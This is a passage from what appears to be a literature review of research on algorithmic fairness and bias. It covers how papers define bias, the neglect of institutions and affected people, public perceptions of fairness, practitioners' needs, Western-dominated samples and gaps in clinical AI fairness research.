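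Ghosh and Wilson later found that many papers still did not define bias except mathematically. Of the 189 papers they read, published over ten years at four leading venues, 155 (82%) had no other working definition. In their abstract, they report that 94 of the 155 appeared in the five years after Blodgett and colleagues' review, but in their introduction they give 74 out of 136. Neither figure shows whether the omission has become less common, since the number of papers without a definition can rise just because the field has grown.

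Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, repeated this analysis on 20 papers from 2025 about cultural bias in language models, and likewise concluded that researchers fail to define bias accurately or to identify the people it affects directly and indirectly. Bhandari is more positive when summarising the individual papers, and credits several teams with defining bias concretely and naming the communities at risk. Other teams defined bias as a gap in performance, the kind of technical definition that Ghosh and Wilson did not accept. Bhandari picked the papers by relevance until there were enough to analyse, so they may not be typical.

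Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined how a wider literature of 526 papers treats the people affected by algorithms. The papers were nearly everything published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. They recorded whether the paper dealt with a real application or real people, how seriously it treated the unequal effects of algorithms, and whether it named the groups those effects harm.

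About half of the papers (52%) were concrete in this sense. On unequal effects, 40% mentioned no impact on any person or group, 31% mentioned one without really engaging with it, and 17% discussed such effects at some length without making them their main subject. Of the papers that barely touched on unequal effects, 37% named a particular group, compared with 89% of those that concentrated on them. Race and gender came up far more often than any other characteristic.

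The share of papers that mentioned no impact fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. Most of the improvement came from AIES, where the share fell from 70% to 34%. At FAccT, it was already 32% in 2019 and fell to 22% in 2021.

Two annotators coded 91% of the papers, and their agreement scores were above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the coding was consistent. But an omission is not always a failing, because both conferences cover more than fairness, and there may be no particular reason to discuss unequal harm in a paper on privacy or on explaining predictions. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that 69% of that conference's papers from the same years dealt with fairness. Birhane and colleagues classed 25% of FAccT papers as mentioning no impact, and many of these could be among the 31% that did not deal with fairness. Their 40% is a fair description of two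 conferences on AI ethics, but it probably overstates how often fairness researchers in particular ignore the people affected.

### The institutions around the model

Even a paper that names a group may not examine the institution that uses the model. Birhane and colleagues illustrate this with ProPublica's COMPAS study, one of the most cited works in the 526 papers they reviewed. They found that many researchers used the data to test fairer ways of predicting who would reoffend. Few asked how the data had been collected, why police and courts regard some people as likelier offenders, or whether improving such scores does more harm than good to the groups concerned. None considered how to help convicted people after their release, because nobody had framed the problem to include that question.

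One of Birhane and colleagues' examples is a paper by Taskesen and colleagues, who devised a statistical test of fairness, demonstrated it on the COMPAS data, and warned that a "vicious" inspector could abuse the test. Birhane and colleagues reply that an inspector doing an ordinary job can cause the same harm if the surrounding system is unjust. This is a good answer to the warning but a weaker objection to the test, because a civil rights group could use the test against a court as easily as a court could use it in its own defence. Birhane and colleagues also don't count how many COMPAS papers fall short, so their case study shows that the fault exists but not how common it is.

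Birhane and colleagues' judgements are most open to dispute for the few papers they labelled "inadequate". One team had worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office on a model to direct social services towards people likely to be arrested again. Birhane and colleagues grant that this team discussed equity, but think it gave too little thought to racism in the justice system. Kannan, Roth and Ziani modelled the later effects of affirmative action in university admissions and stated that they had left out past injustice. Birhane and colleagues think a model that omits history is likely to support existing racism. Somebody who thinks a simplified model can be useful if its makers are open about its limits would have coded that paper differently. The annotators agreed closely, but this does not show that their coding was right, because they had drawn up the guidelines together.

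Laufer and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion. They coded 224 FAccT papers by topic and research design, and labelled 61.3% as science or engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts, and 9.9% as law. Almost a third of the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews. Legal, social and ethical themes grew over the four years studied and were among the most prominent by 2021. FAccT therefore seems to have had some room for social research.

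FAccT papers also relied far less on the standard datasets than the papers Hort and colleagues reviewed did. Of the 75 FAccT papers that used an existing dataset, 18.7% used Adult and 17.3% used COMPAS. Some of this difference is to be expected, because Hort and colleagues counted only experiments on bias mitigation.

Laufer and colleagues found that work on government and procedure was missing. Most of the fairness papers dealt with gaps in outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the decision process was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards that companies would use to supervise themselves, and contained very little on regulation or how to enforce it. Kleinberg, who helped prove that fairness metrics conflict, is a coauthor, so this criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's.

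Laufer and colleagues also wrote to 918 people who had published, reviewed or helped to organise at FAccT, and 60 replied. Some complained of "solutionism", the habit of improving a technology bit by bit without asking whether anyone should use it. Others had the opposite complaint. One described hearing people speak with "true disdain towards engineers", and another asked whether the community wanted to do things or complain about them. The response rate of 6.5% is too low to show which complaint is more common. Two thirds of those who described their politics chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian", so the replies also lack the views of conservative critics. Laufer and colleagues say they lean left and began convinced that the conference needed a wider range of topics and politics.

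Reviewers also differ over what counts as social. Researchers on AI bias study gender more than any other characteristic, and it appears in 151 of Ghosh and Wilson's 189 papers. For *A systematic review of socio-technical gender bias in AI algorithms*, Hall and Ellis (2023) searched four databases for work on gender bias and screened 3,401 papers. They kept 177, set aside 112 as purely technical, and analysed 64, of which 21 were both social and technical. Their figures don't quite add up, because taking 112 from 177 leaves 65, but they report 57, and then a total of 64 after adding eight papers from reference lists. Depending on which figure is wrong, between 63% and 68% of the papers from the search were purely technical, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that most research on gender bias in AI ignores the social side.

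The 64 remaining papers are less social than the label suggests, as 72% came from computer science. They cited the design of algorithms and the training data equally often as causes of gender bias. The most common complaints about design were that development teams lacked diversity (43%) and that developers were unaware of bias (36%). Hall and Ellis classed 57% of the remedies as improvements to the design process, such as hiring more women or keeping a person in charge of an automated system. Another 33% came under due process, and 28% of those, or about 9% of all remedies, were legal regulation. Most of these authors therefore looked for the social side of gender bias inside the company that builds the system, whereas Birhane and colleagues would look first at the police force or welfare office that uses it. The percentages show only how often authors mentioned a remedy, so they are not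 evidence that a more diverse team produces a fairer model.

### Engineers and the human sciences compared

Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) draw the sharpest contrast in *Fairness Across Fields*, which compares writing on fairness in software engineering with writing in human sciences such as sociology, law and communication. For software engineering, they conducted a tertiary review of 45 existing reviews, dated 2017 to 2025. For the human sciences, they conducted a rapid review, which has simpler procedures than a systematic one, and selected 25 articles dated 2016 to 2025. In both, they examined how authors define fairness, what benefits it has, how to promote it and what stands in the way. They dropped a further question about metrics for the human sciences because it didn't fit the articles.

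All 45 engineering reviews define fairness as the absence of discrimination in the distribution of outcomes. Of these, 19 also define it by how decisions are made and 19 as a formal property of the system, with some overlap. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 articles treat fairness as shaped by history, power and inequality. The proposed remedies also differ, although the categories match only roughly.

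| Remedy | 45 engineering reviews | 25 human sciences articles |
|---|---|---|
| Change the algorithm or model | 39 | no such category |
| Change the data | 33 | no such category |
| Involve people | 13 (human oversight and participation) | 11 (participation of those affected) |
| Use the law | 5 | 10 |
| Educate users and developers | 1 | 7 |
| Refuse to build some systems | no such category | 7 |

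Twenty of the 25 articles criticize people who work on AI for failing to deal with the complexity of social life. Ten of those also argue that technical fairness work reproduces the hierarchies it is supposed to correct.

The method produced part of this contrast. The engineering search required the phrase "software engineering", and Valença and de Souza Santos excluded any review from outside that field, so a technical emphasis was likely. Their two inclusion criteria for the human sciences were that a study should examine the social effects of algorithms through the human sciences and that it should criticise engineers' approaches to fair technology. They don't explain whether an article had to meet both. If it did, it is surprising that five of the 25 did not make the main complaint about practitioners. Even if either was enough, the criteria favoured critics, so the figure of 20 out of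 25 is weak evidence of how sociologists or lawyers in general regard fairness engineering.

The two sets also contain different kinds of text. A review of a hundred papers will mention many remedies in passing, while a single article usually argues for one or two. This should have made the engineering reviews look broader than the individual articles, so the low numbers for the reviews are more informative than they seem. Legal regulation came up in only five of the 45 engineering reviews, and education in only one. The search terms did not exclude these subjects, though engineers who wanted to write about them may have published elsewhere.

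The best remaining evidence comes from engineering reviewers. The challenge they mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context, and several added that technical methods cannot address the root causes of discrimination. Neither the search for engineering reviews nor the criteria for including them required such statements. The reviewers largely agree with the critics about the problem, yet the remedies in their reviews are overwhelmingly changes to models and data, which do not address it.

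The comparison can't show how research as a whole divides between the two approaches, because an article that combined them might have qualified for neither set. Dolata and colleagues coded 310 articles that included both kinds of work, so their results are more useful for that question.

Valença and de Souza Santos also give an example of harm that no fairness metric would detect. In Rio de Janeiro, several Uber drivers were killed after navigation software sent them through areas under militia control. The software had data on streets and traffic but not on who controlled a neighbourhood. This is a fairness problem because some drivers can turn down a risky trip more easily than others, though a critic could call it a safety failure, since the route was dangerous for anyone who followed it. A metric that compares the app's outputs across groups would reveal neither the danger nor drivers'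 unequal ability to refuse the trip.

### What these reviewers want instead

The critics' simplest demand is that researchers name the harm. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to explain in every paper on bias which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to state the values behind that judgement. As an example, they cite four papers in which researchers reported only that language software performed worse on African-American English. In two later papers on filters for offensive language, researchers explained that readers may come to think worse of the dialect, platforms may delete more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Other researchers can test each of these claims, so this demand is about as easy to check as Hort and colleagues' advice to use at least three datasets, and meeting it takes perhaps a paragraph.

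Blodgett and colleagues think even the two later papers should have gone further and drawn on research about language and race. Speakers of the dialect already face penalties at school, when looking for housing, and in court, where people misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A filter that deletes their posts adds to this long-standing injustice, and researchers will miss that if they treat the dialect as just another difficult kind of text.

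Taking institutions into account requires more of researchers. Birhane and colleagues point to a computer system that the Kansas City police began using in the 1960s. It used the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area to help decide where to send officers, which led to heavier surveillance of black residents. Someone who knew this history would have less reason to treat predictive policing as a new problem with a statistical solution. Laufer and colleagues want more research on governance. In ten of the 25 human sciences articles, the authors look to the law, particularly to combinations of anti-discrimination and data protection rules.

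Participation means giving the people a system affects a say in it. Birhane and colleagues commend Krafft and colleagues, who worked with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation to design a toolkit for auditing AI systems. This goes further than the "human in the loop" that many engineers recommend, who is often an employee who checks a model's decisions and may catch mistakes but has no power over what the system is for. Blodgett and colleagues object that technical mitigation usually leaves that power with technologists, and they want researchers to question this.

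The most radical demand is that some systems not be built. Seven of the 25 articles argue that certain technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. Blodgett and colleagues similarly complain that fairness techniques are built on the assumption that an automated system should exist. A mitigation method can't correct that assumption, because it can only improve a model.

The case for refusing an AI system depends on what would happen without it. If a city decides against face recognition in its streets, often nobody will track the people who walk there, and the harm does not occur. If a court gives up its risk score, a judge still has to decide who waits for trial in jail, perhaps with the same prejudices and with no error rates for anyone to inspect. An argument for giving up the score therefore has to include evidence about how the judge decides.

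## The view that the people involved are missing

Some reviewers complain that fairness researchers know too little about the people on whom fairness depends. In the case of a court risk score, these people include the judge who would have to decide without the score, the defendants who live with the decision, the engineers who build the score, and the researchers who test improved versions on earlier defendants' records. This complaint is separate from the one about institutions and power, because a researcher can condemn a court system without speaking to defendants, or survey defendants without asking whether the courts are just.

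### What people consider fair

*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 empirical studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithmic decisions and found that the evidence came almost exclusively from Western democracies. The 2021 version covered 39 studies with more than 25,000 responses. Twenty-three of those studies took place in the United States, two each in the UK and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four covered several countries, and five did not specify a country.

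Of the 39 studies, 22 were surveys or experiments, seven used qualitative methods such as interviews, and ten combined the two. Eleven dealt with criminal justice and seven with work, especially hiring. Researchers typically presented a decision to respondents and asked how fair it seemed. Starke and colleagues want survey experts to work with computer scientists who can build systems, so that studies can use real ones instead of hypothetical ones. That would be an improvement, because somebody reading about a bail decision may judge it differently from somebody waiting for one.

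People seem to care a lot about what information an algorithm uses. In one study of criminal risk scores, respondents cared most about whether a piece of information was relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome. Respondents in another study disliked the use of race or gender in pretrial decisions, but many more accepted it once they learned that it could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Their first reaction matches the common belief that deleting a protected attribute makes a model fair, but apparently a little explanation can change that reaction.

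Researchers have also asked people to choose between fairness metrics. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity best matched most respondents' choices, for predictions of both crime and skin cancer. Hardt and colleagues criticise this metric, and Chouldechova doubts that it suits predictions of crime, so the public and experts may disagree. Starke and colleagues suspect that people choose demographic parity because the alternatives are too complicated for a lay audience. In a separate study, respondents were more likely to reject a mathematical definition of fairness when they understood it.

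Judgements of fairness also depend on who makes them. In two studies, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it gave them what they wanted. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to let an algorithm use race and gender.

On several questions, the findings conflict:

| Question | Some studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Do people think algorithms decide more fairly than humans? | Yes, in general (54% against 33%) and for university admissions | No, for hiring and criminal justice |
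| Does transparency make an algorithm seem fairer? | Yes | No significant effect |
| Do people who know more about computing think algorithms are fairer? | Yes | No, they think them less fair |
| Does accuracy matter more than equality when the stakes are high? | Yes | No, ethical considerations matter more than accuracy |

Some of this disagreement may be about measurement. Seven studies relied on a single question, while 16 adapted other researchers' scales, most of which were designed for human decisions. Araujo and colleagues found that people thought algorithms were fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice, whereas Nagtegaal found that people preferred humans for complex decisions. Starke and colleagues contrast these findings, but they may be compatible, because a high-impact decision can still be simple.

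How fair people find an algorithm also depends on the alternative to it. In an American experiment on policing, black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when they felt that their group lacked representation among the humans. A single average for "trust in algorithms" would hide this difference. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (2024), the researchers needed 23 codes to describe the reasons participants gave, in their own words, for their judgements.

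The finding about self-interest and the research on explanations both give designers good reason not to simply give people whatever they consider fair. In one study, explanations made an algorithm seem less fair when they helped people see that it distributed something unevenly, so an organisation that cared only about perceptions would sometimes do better to explain less. Starke and colleagues also warn against designing systems by popular opinion alone. But perceptions have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Job applicants who thought an automated selection process was unfair were less interested in the job, and some kinds of perceived unfairness made them more likely to sue.

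### What the builders say they need

Engineers need different things from fairness research. Richardson and Gilbert (2021), in *A Framework for Fairness*, reviewed studies in which researchers interviewed or observed practitioners. They call the review systematic but don't describe their search or say how many papers they covered, so it is closer to a narrative survey. It can't show how common each of the practitioners' complaints is, although many recur in several studies.

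Practitioners can use software toolkits, which calculate fairness metrics and sometimes correct a model, and checklists of ethical questions for each stage of a project. Among the toolkits, AI Fairness 360 measures and reduces unfairness, Aequitas only measures it, and Google's What-If Tool can compare at most two models.

Richardson and Gilbert report several faults in these tools. Many of the metrics require data on protected attributes, which many teams don't have and some may not lawfully collect. Many also check one attribute at a time. Suppose a model serves equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men, and its error rate is 20% for black women and for white men but 10% for the other two groups. Its error rate is then 15% for women, for men, for black people and for white people, so separate checks on sex and race would show no disparity.

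How people use the tools also causes problems. In one study, most practitioners greatly overestimated what a toolkit could do, and trusted it partly because it was publicly available and produced charts. Other practitioners found toolkits and checklists overwhelming, or felt unqualified to use them.

Practitioners asked for guidance specific to their field, methods that work on large datasets, tutorials, advice on what to do after finding a problem, and help explaining fairness to managers and clients. Some of these requests conflict. A toolkit that hides minor disparities and recommends a next step would be less overwhelming. But its developers would decide which disparities count as minor, and users who already trust toolkits too much would have even less reason to think for themselves.

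Other needs have little to do with software. Practitioners said in interviews that they did not know whom to tell about a problem, that fairness work often went unpaid, and that raising ethical questions could harm their careers. In the 1980s, for example, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used an algorithm to screen applicants, after checking that it agreed with human selectors 90–95% of the time. Staff noticed a worrying pattern and complained, but an internal board took the algorithm's agreement with human decisions as proof that it was not biased. The UK's racial equality commission later found that it penalised applicants with names that did not sound European. The staff had spotted the problem without a toolkit, but they needed an employer prepared to investigate it. Richardson and Gilbert therefore address many of their recommendations to organisations, such as setting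 up fairness teams and review boards.

### Who takes part in correcting a system

In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) examined which people would have to act for a proposed remedy to work. They searched seven conferences in machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) for papers from 2018 to 2024 that proposed a way to reduce bias. They kept 100 papers out of 833 search results, and 72 of the 100 proposed an algorithm. They identified the roles that each remedy required, and some papers could involve several.

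| Role | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engineers and data scientists | 97 |
| Policymakers | 16 |
| Annotators, who label the data | 9 |
| Domain experts, such as clinicians | 5 |
| End users, such as social workers | 4 |

The figure of 97 is less surprising given that Hashky and Ragan excluded papers that only detected bias or audited a system, since almost any remedy for a biased model needs an engineer to apply it. They also often had to infer the roles because the papers did not state them. The small numbers are more informative, although the count for users may be lower because Hashky and Ragan left out papers on people's own cognitive biases, such as confirmation bias, unless the papers examined biased human feedback to AI systems.

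The table has no separate role for the people a system judges, such as a rejected applicant who appeals a decision or a defendant who points out a mistake in the records. Some of the papers did involve affected communities. Suresh and colleagues, for example, worked with activists to design datasets on the killing of women, but Hashky and Ragan counted the activists as domain experts.

Hashky and Ragan also classified the remedies by the stage of a system's life in which they take effect: design, data curation, development or deployment. They placed 75 papers in development, 30 in design, 18 in data curation and only seven in deployment, with some papers in more than one stage. None of the seven deployment papers proposed an algorithm.

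The neglect of deployment matters because the people who use a model can make its decisions fairer or less fair. Cheng and colleagues studied how child welfare workers reduced racial disparities in algorithmic decisions. Peng and colleagues found that hiring decisions varied with the decision-maker's gender and with the balance of men and women in the occupation. Tests on a fixed dataset miss both effects, because they depend on what people do after seeing the model's output.

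Methods also differ between disciplines. At the three machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), researchers relied on experiments with benchmark datasets. Researchers at CHI, the main HCI conference, and at FAccT and HCOMP also used interviews, case studies and experiments with users. Of the 100 papers, ten used experiments with users, nine used case studies, and five used surveys, interviews or focus groups.

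Hashky and Ragan conclude that machine learning researchers tend to care more about performance and HCI researchers more about fairness, since 60% of the papers aimed at fairness came from HCI conferences. This conclusion depends heavily on their counting FAccT as an HCI conference. FAccT supplied 32 of the 50 HCI papers, it exists to publish work on fairness, and 62% of its papers in the sample proposed algorithms. The evidence that the two fields use different methods is stronger than the evidence that they have different motives.

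### Whose data researchers use

FAccT papers that survey people or test algorithms on data about people usually rely on Americans. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) takes its acronym from critics in psychology, who complain that researchers generalise about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It examined 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the 128 that used data about people whose country it could establish. In 63% of these, everyone was from the United States. In 108 (84%), everyone was from Western countries, which hold less than 12% of the world's population. Nine papers used only people from elsewhere, and 11 used both.

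"Western" here follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, which places Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina outside the West. Septiandri and colleagues admit that this division is too simple. But a different classification would not change the American share.

Most of the people counted as participants never took part in a study. In 90 of the 128 papers, researchers used only existing datasets, most often Adult (23 papers), COMPAS (21) and German Credit (13). Septiandri and colleagues counted everybody in a dataset again each time a paper used it, so the 1,000 customers in German Credit became 13,000 participants. By this count, 93.6% of participants were American, but that figure mostly reflects repeated use of a few large US surveys, so the share of papers is a better guide than the share of participants.

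To compare countries of different sizes, they calculated a ratio for each one:

ratio = country's share of papers / country's share of world population.

A ratio of 1 means that researchers study a country in proportion to its population. The United States scored 10.85 and India 0.20. They then tested whether richer, better educated and more democratic countries had higher ratios, using Kendall's rank correlation. This takes every possible pair of countries and, ignoring ties, works out

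τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

For wealth, τ was 0.35, so the richer country had the higher ratio in about two thirds of pairs. For CHI, τ was 0.50, even though a smaller share of its papers (76%) were exclusively Western. Septiandri and colleagues tested several explanations for this difference, but none worked.

The correlation is probably the weaker measure. It uses only the ranking of the countries, so the United States could lose half of its participants without changing the result. It also leaves out every country that researchers never studied, and FAccT papers covered only 50 countries. Small countries distort it further. Iceland, with one paper, had a ratio of almost 94, far higher than that of the United States, which had 106 papers.

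The same measure gave a very different result for another conference. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, applied it to 420 papers on social media from the same five years and found that only 37% were exclusively Western. But when a paper did not give the users' countries, they assumed that the users matched the platform's worldwide audience. A study of Twitter users who were all American could therefore count as international. Without this assumption, the results were more Western, so the real gap between the two conferences is probably smaller than the gap between the percentages.

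A study of bail in Florida needs data from Florida, but a narrow sample becomes a problem when researchers draw general conclusions from it, or when companies export a design along with its assumptions. A phone lock protects privacy if each phone has one user, but in parts of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, refusing to share a phone may be socially unacceptable, and women may have particularly little choice. Fairness research has similar gaps. For example, the Adult dataset records race and sex but not caste, so nobody can use it to check whether a method protects lower-caste applicants.

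Septiandri and colleagues recommend that researchers collect more of their own data, and attribute the little diversity they found to researchers who ran interviews or surveys. However, only 35 of the papers relied entirely on such data, and the difference was not statistically significant. Newer work shows that local data can broaden the topics studied. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) asked Bangladeshi students about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, whereas Western studies mostly cover courts and hiring. But university students are a narrow group in any country, and reliance on undergraduates was part of the original complaint in psychology.

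### Whether the missing research is elsewhere

Researchers do study what people think of these systems, but some of that work may appear in places where reviewers of algorithms don't look. The number of studies each review found partly supports this. Starke and colleagues had 39 studies in 2021 and 58 a year later. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) covered 200 papers from CHI and FAccT alone. The reviewers may have used different criteria, but the first search was narrow. It required a title to combine a term such as "algorithm" or "machine learning" with one such as "fair" or "bias", so it would have missed a title about trust in "AI" unless another paper led the reviewers to it.

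Searching beyond computing databases does much less to fix the geographical gap. Starke and colleagues searched a psychology database as well as computing ones and still found mostly American studies. Van Berkel and colleagues found that authors and participants came mainly from the United States. Xivuri and Twinomurinzi found little fairness research from Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Oceania. Language may explain part of this, because Starke and colleagues included only studies in English and say they cannot judge what exists in other languages.

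The objection also doesn't explain why the two kinds of research remain so separate. Hashky and Ragan found no user experiments, interviews or other human-centred methods in the 72 papers that proposed an algorithm, although several of those papers appeared at FAccT, where other researchers were using such methods. A new way of training a model can be worth publishing without such studies, provided that somebody later tries it in a court or an office. Of the 100 remedies in the sample, however, researchers had tested only two in real use.

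## The view that medicine is thinly covered

Medical reviewers share the complaint that hardly anyone tests fairness methods in real use, and they add three of their own: many branches of medicine have almost no fairness research, doctors take little part in the research there is, and computer scientists designed most of the metrics with loans or prison sentences in mind. The first reviewers to make this case had few papers to draw on, but a much larger review from 2025 makes their case easier to judge.

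### The first medical reviews

Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, looked for studies of whether clinical models treat racial groups differently. In September 2021 they searched three databases and Google Scholar, found 635 records and kept 12 papers, nine of them from the United States. Only one paper, by Obermeyer and colleagues, studied a model in routine use, a program that scored American patients' health needs by the cost of their care. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their care cost less, so those with the same score as white patients were sicker. Two papers studied models that researchers had tested prospectively, on new patients, and the other nine studied models tested only internally.

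Huang and colleagues concluded that medical researchers apply fairness principles inconsistently. Nine of the 12 teams they reviewed checked only one metric. None of the teams that used a hospital's own data published that data, so outsiders can't repeat those analyses. In one of the reviewed papers, Abubakar and colleagues built software to tell burned skin from healthy skin, and its accuracy varied with the patients used to train and test it. It was 83.4% accurate when trained on African patients and tested on white patients, 87.5% when trained on white patients and tested on African patients, and 99.5% when trained on both.

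Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, reviewed models that learn from electronic health records, where hospitals keep diagnoses, test results and treatments. Their search covered 2010 to December 2023 and returned 450 articles, of which they kept 20. No health service had put any of the models into use. Eight of the 20 studies used only general measures such as accuracy, which can be high overall even when a model performs poorly for one group. Some likely causes of bias also got little attention. For example, only one paper dealt with the bias that arises when a model learns from records of outdated treatments.

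Chen and colleagues call for standard reporting and for systematic tests in real health care. Their selection rules partly explain why they had so few papers. They discarded 35 qualitative studies, then rejected another 66 articles after reading them in full because those articles gave no clear method for detecting or reducing bias. Their collection is therefore good evidence about how engineers handle bias in health records, but it can't show what doctors or patients think of the results.

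Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, found 687 papers and kept 63, the earliest from 2019. Most of the work dealt with brain scans, photographs of skin or chest X-rays. Xu and colleagues attribute the interest in chest X-rays to the size of the available collections, so researchers seem to choose subjects with plenty of data. The review's table lists only one study devoted to breast MRI. Xu and colleagues also criticize researchers' reliance on mathematical definitions of fairness, which can show that a model does worse for one group but not why.

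These reviews give conflicting impressions of whether bias mitigation works in medicine. In Huang and colleagues' review, all eight teams that tried it reported success, as did 12 of the 15 in Chen and colleagues' review. But Xu and colleagues describe a study by Zong and colleagues that compared ten mitigation methods on nine medical datasets, and none beat an ordinary model by a statistically significant margin. A separate comparison on chest X-rays gave similar results. The comparisons are more convincing than the teams' own reports, because a team testing its own method usually chooses the metric and the data, and may not publish a failure.

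In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) argued, without searching for papers or counting them, that fairness researchers too readily treat any difference between groups as bias. Men get the most common type of lung cancer more often than women, for instance, so an accurate model will give men higher risks on average. Such a difference may be partly biological and partly the result of unfair treatment, and a fairness metric can't separate the two.

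Liu and colleagues' best example comes from Singapore, where Malay women with breast cancer had worse outcomes than other women. Researchers found that, for cultural reasons, these women were more hesitant to seek examination and treatment, and so were diagnosed late. Adjusting a model to perform equally well for every ethnic group would not stop the late diagnoses. Knowing their cause suggests steps that might help, such as better outreach. Liu and colleagues therefore want clinicians to help decide which differences matter, instead of only describing the setting at the start and checking the predictions at the end.

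### A map of the empty cells

The fullest test of these claims is *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025), by Liu, Ning and colleagues, who are much the same team. They searched five databases up to 24 September 2024, found 11,133 papers and kept 467. They then drew evidence gap maps, which are tables with one feature of the research along each side and the number of papers in each cell. An empty cell means that none of the papers they kept combined those two features.

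Liu and colleagues cross-tabulated medical fields with types of data, with attributes such as race or skin tone, and with whether the data were public. They did the same for fairness metrics with types of data and attributes, and for mitigation methods with types of algorithm. These tables show gaps that totals alone would not. Dermatology has plenty of fairness research, but it deals mainly with images, whereas researchers in mental health have used all seven types of data on the map. Although 31 papers used post-processing and several dealt with language models or other generative AI, no paper applied post-processing to such a model. This gap matters to any hospital that buys a finished language model and can change only its outputs.

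Liu and colleagues did not map medical fields against fairness metrics, so their maps don't show which metrics researchers have tried in a given field, such as cardiology. Some empty cells also don't need filling. For example, a field that doesn't use photographs doesn't need a fairness study of them.

Nine fields had fewer than five papers each:

- anaesthesiology
- family medicine
- haematology
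- immunology
- occupational health
- oral health
- otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat)
- physical medicine and rehabilitation
- rheumatology

A low count of fairness studies might only mean that a field uses little AI. Liu and colleagues checked this for oral health, where they found one fairness study, while an earlier review had found about 200 studies of AI published up to 2020. This comparison is much stronger evidence of neglect than the low count alone. The count for family medicine is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues put papers that fitted no specialty into a general category for health informatics and policy, and some of those papers may concern patients whom a family doctor would treat.

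### Data, attributes and metrics in the 467 papers

All 467 papers relied on retrospective data, meaning records that already existed. Such data can show that a model would have missed more illness in women than in men, but not whether doctors using the model would have treated women worse, because the doctors might have noticed its mistakes or trusted it too much.

Two thirds of the papers (66%) used only public datasets. These are some of the most popular:

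| Dataset | Contents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | Intensive care records from a Boston hospital | 24 using fixed patient data, 9 using measurements over time, 6 using text |
| ISIC | Images of skin lesions | 20 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays from Stanford | 18 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Images of skin conditions, with skin tone recorded | 13 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital | 13 |
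| MEPS | A US survey of medical spending | 13 |

No medical dataset dominates as Adult does in general research on bias mitigation. Of the 241 public datasets that Liu and colleagues identified, 226 appeared in fewer than five papers, so researchers often cannot compare two methods on the same patients. The popular datasets are also narrow, and a model that treats groups equally in one Boston intensive care unit may not do so in a rural clinic.

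The attributes researchers checked most often were race or ethnicity (56% of papers), sex or gender (52%) and age (30%). Liu and colleagues think this list is too short for medicine, where bias can enter through an ordinary laboratory measurement. Their example is the MELD score, which helps decide who receives a liver transplant and uses blood creatinine as a sign of kidney trouble. Women usually have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same standard to both, so it underestimates how ill women are and makes them less likely to receive a liver. Comparing the sexes could reveal this gap, but it takes medical knowledge to find the cause and suggest a remedy, such as measuring a different substance.

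Group fairness appeared in 93.1% of the papers, individual fairness in only 4.3%, and the question of how to share something limited among patients or hospitals in 3.9%. Most papers in the last group were about hospitals that train a model together and want to share its benefits fairly. Liu and colleagues found little on how to distribute physical resources, such as vaccines or organs.

Of the 435 papers on group fairness, 346 compared some measure of performance between groups, such as the true positive rate, but only 14 compared calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. This is worrying because doctors often act on the predicted risk itself. If a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%, that patient may go without a treatment that both doctor and patient would have wanted. There is little sign of improvement, since the share was also roughly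 3% (nine of about 270 papers on group fairness) in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, for which the search ended nine months earlier.

### How often clinicians take part

Liu and colleagues found clinicians involved in 33 of the 467 papers, or 7%. In 16 of these, clinicians judged whether a model's outputs were accurate and fair. In 12, they took part in experiments on how a model affects decisions, a very small number for a field that exists to influence decisions. In just five, they gave feedback that researchers used to improve the system. Actual involvement is probably higher, because many medical papers have doctors as authors, who may have shaped the research in ways that went unreported.

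Clinicians can also suggest remedies that don't involve changing the model. If a model tends to miss a disease in one group, a hospital could offer those patients an extra test or an earlier appointment. Liu and colleagues found that researchers had rarely developed such arrangements, and recommend that they do.

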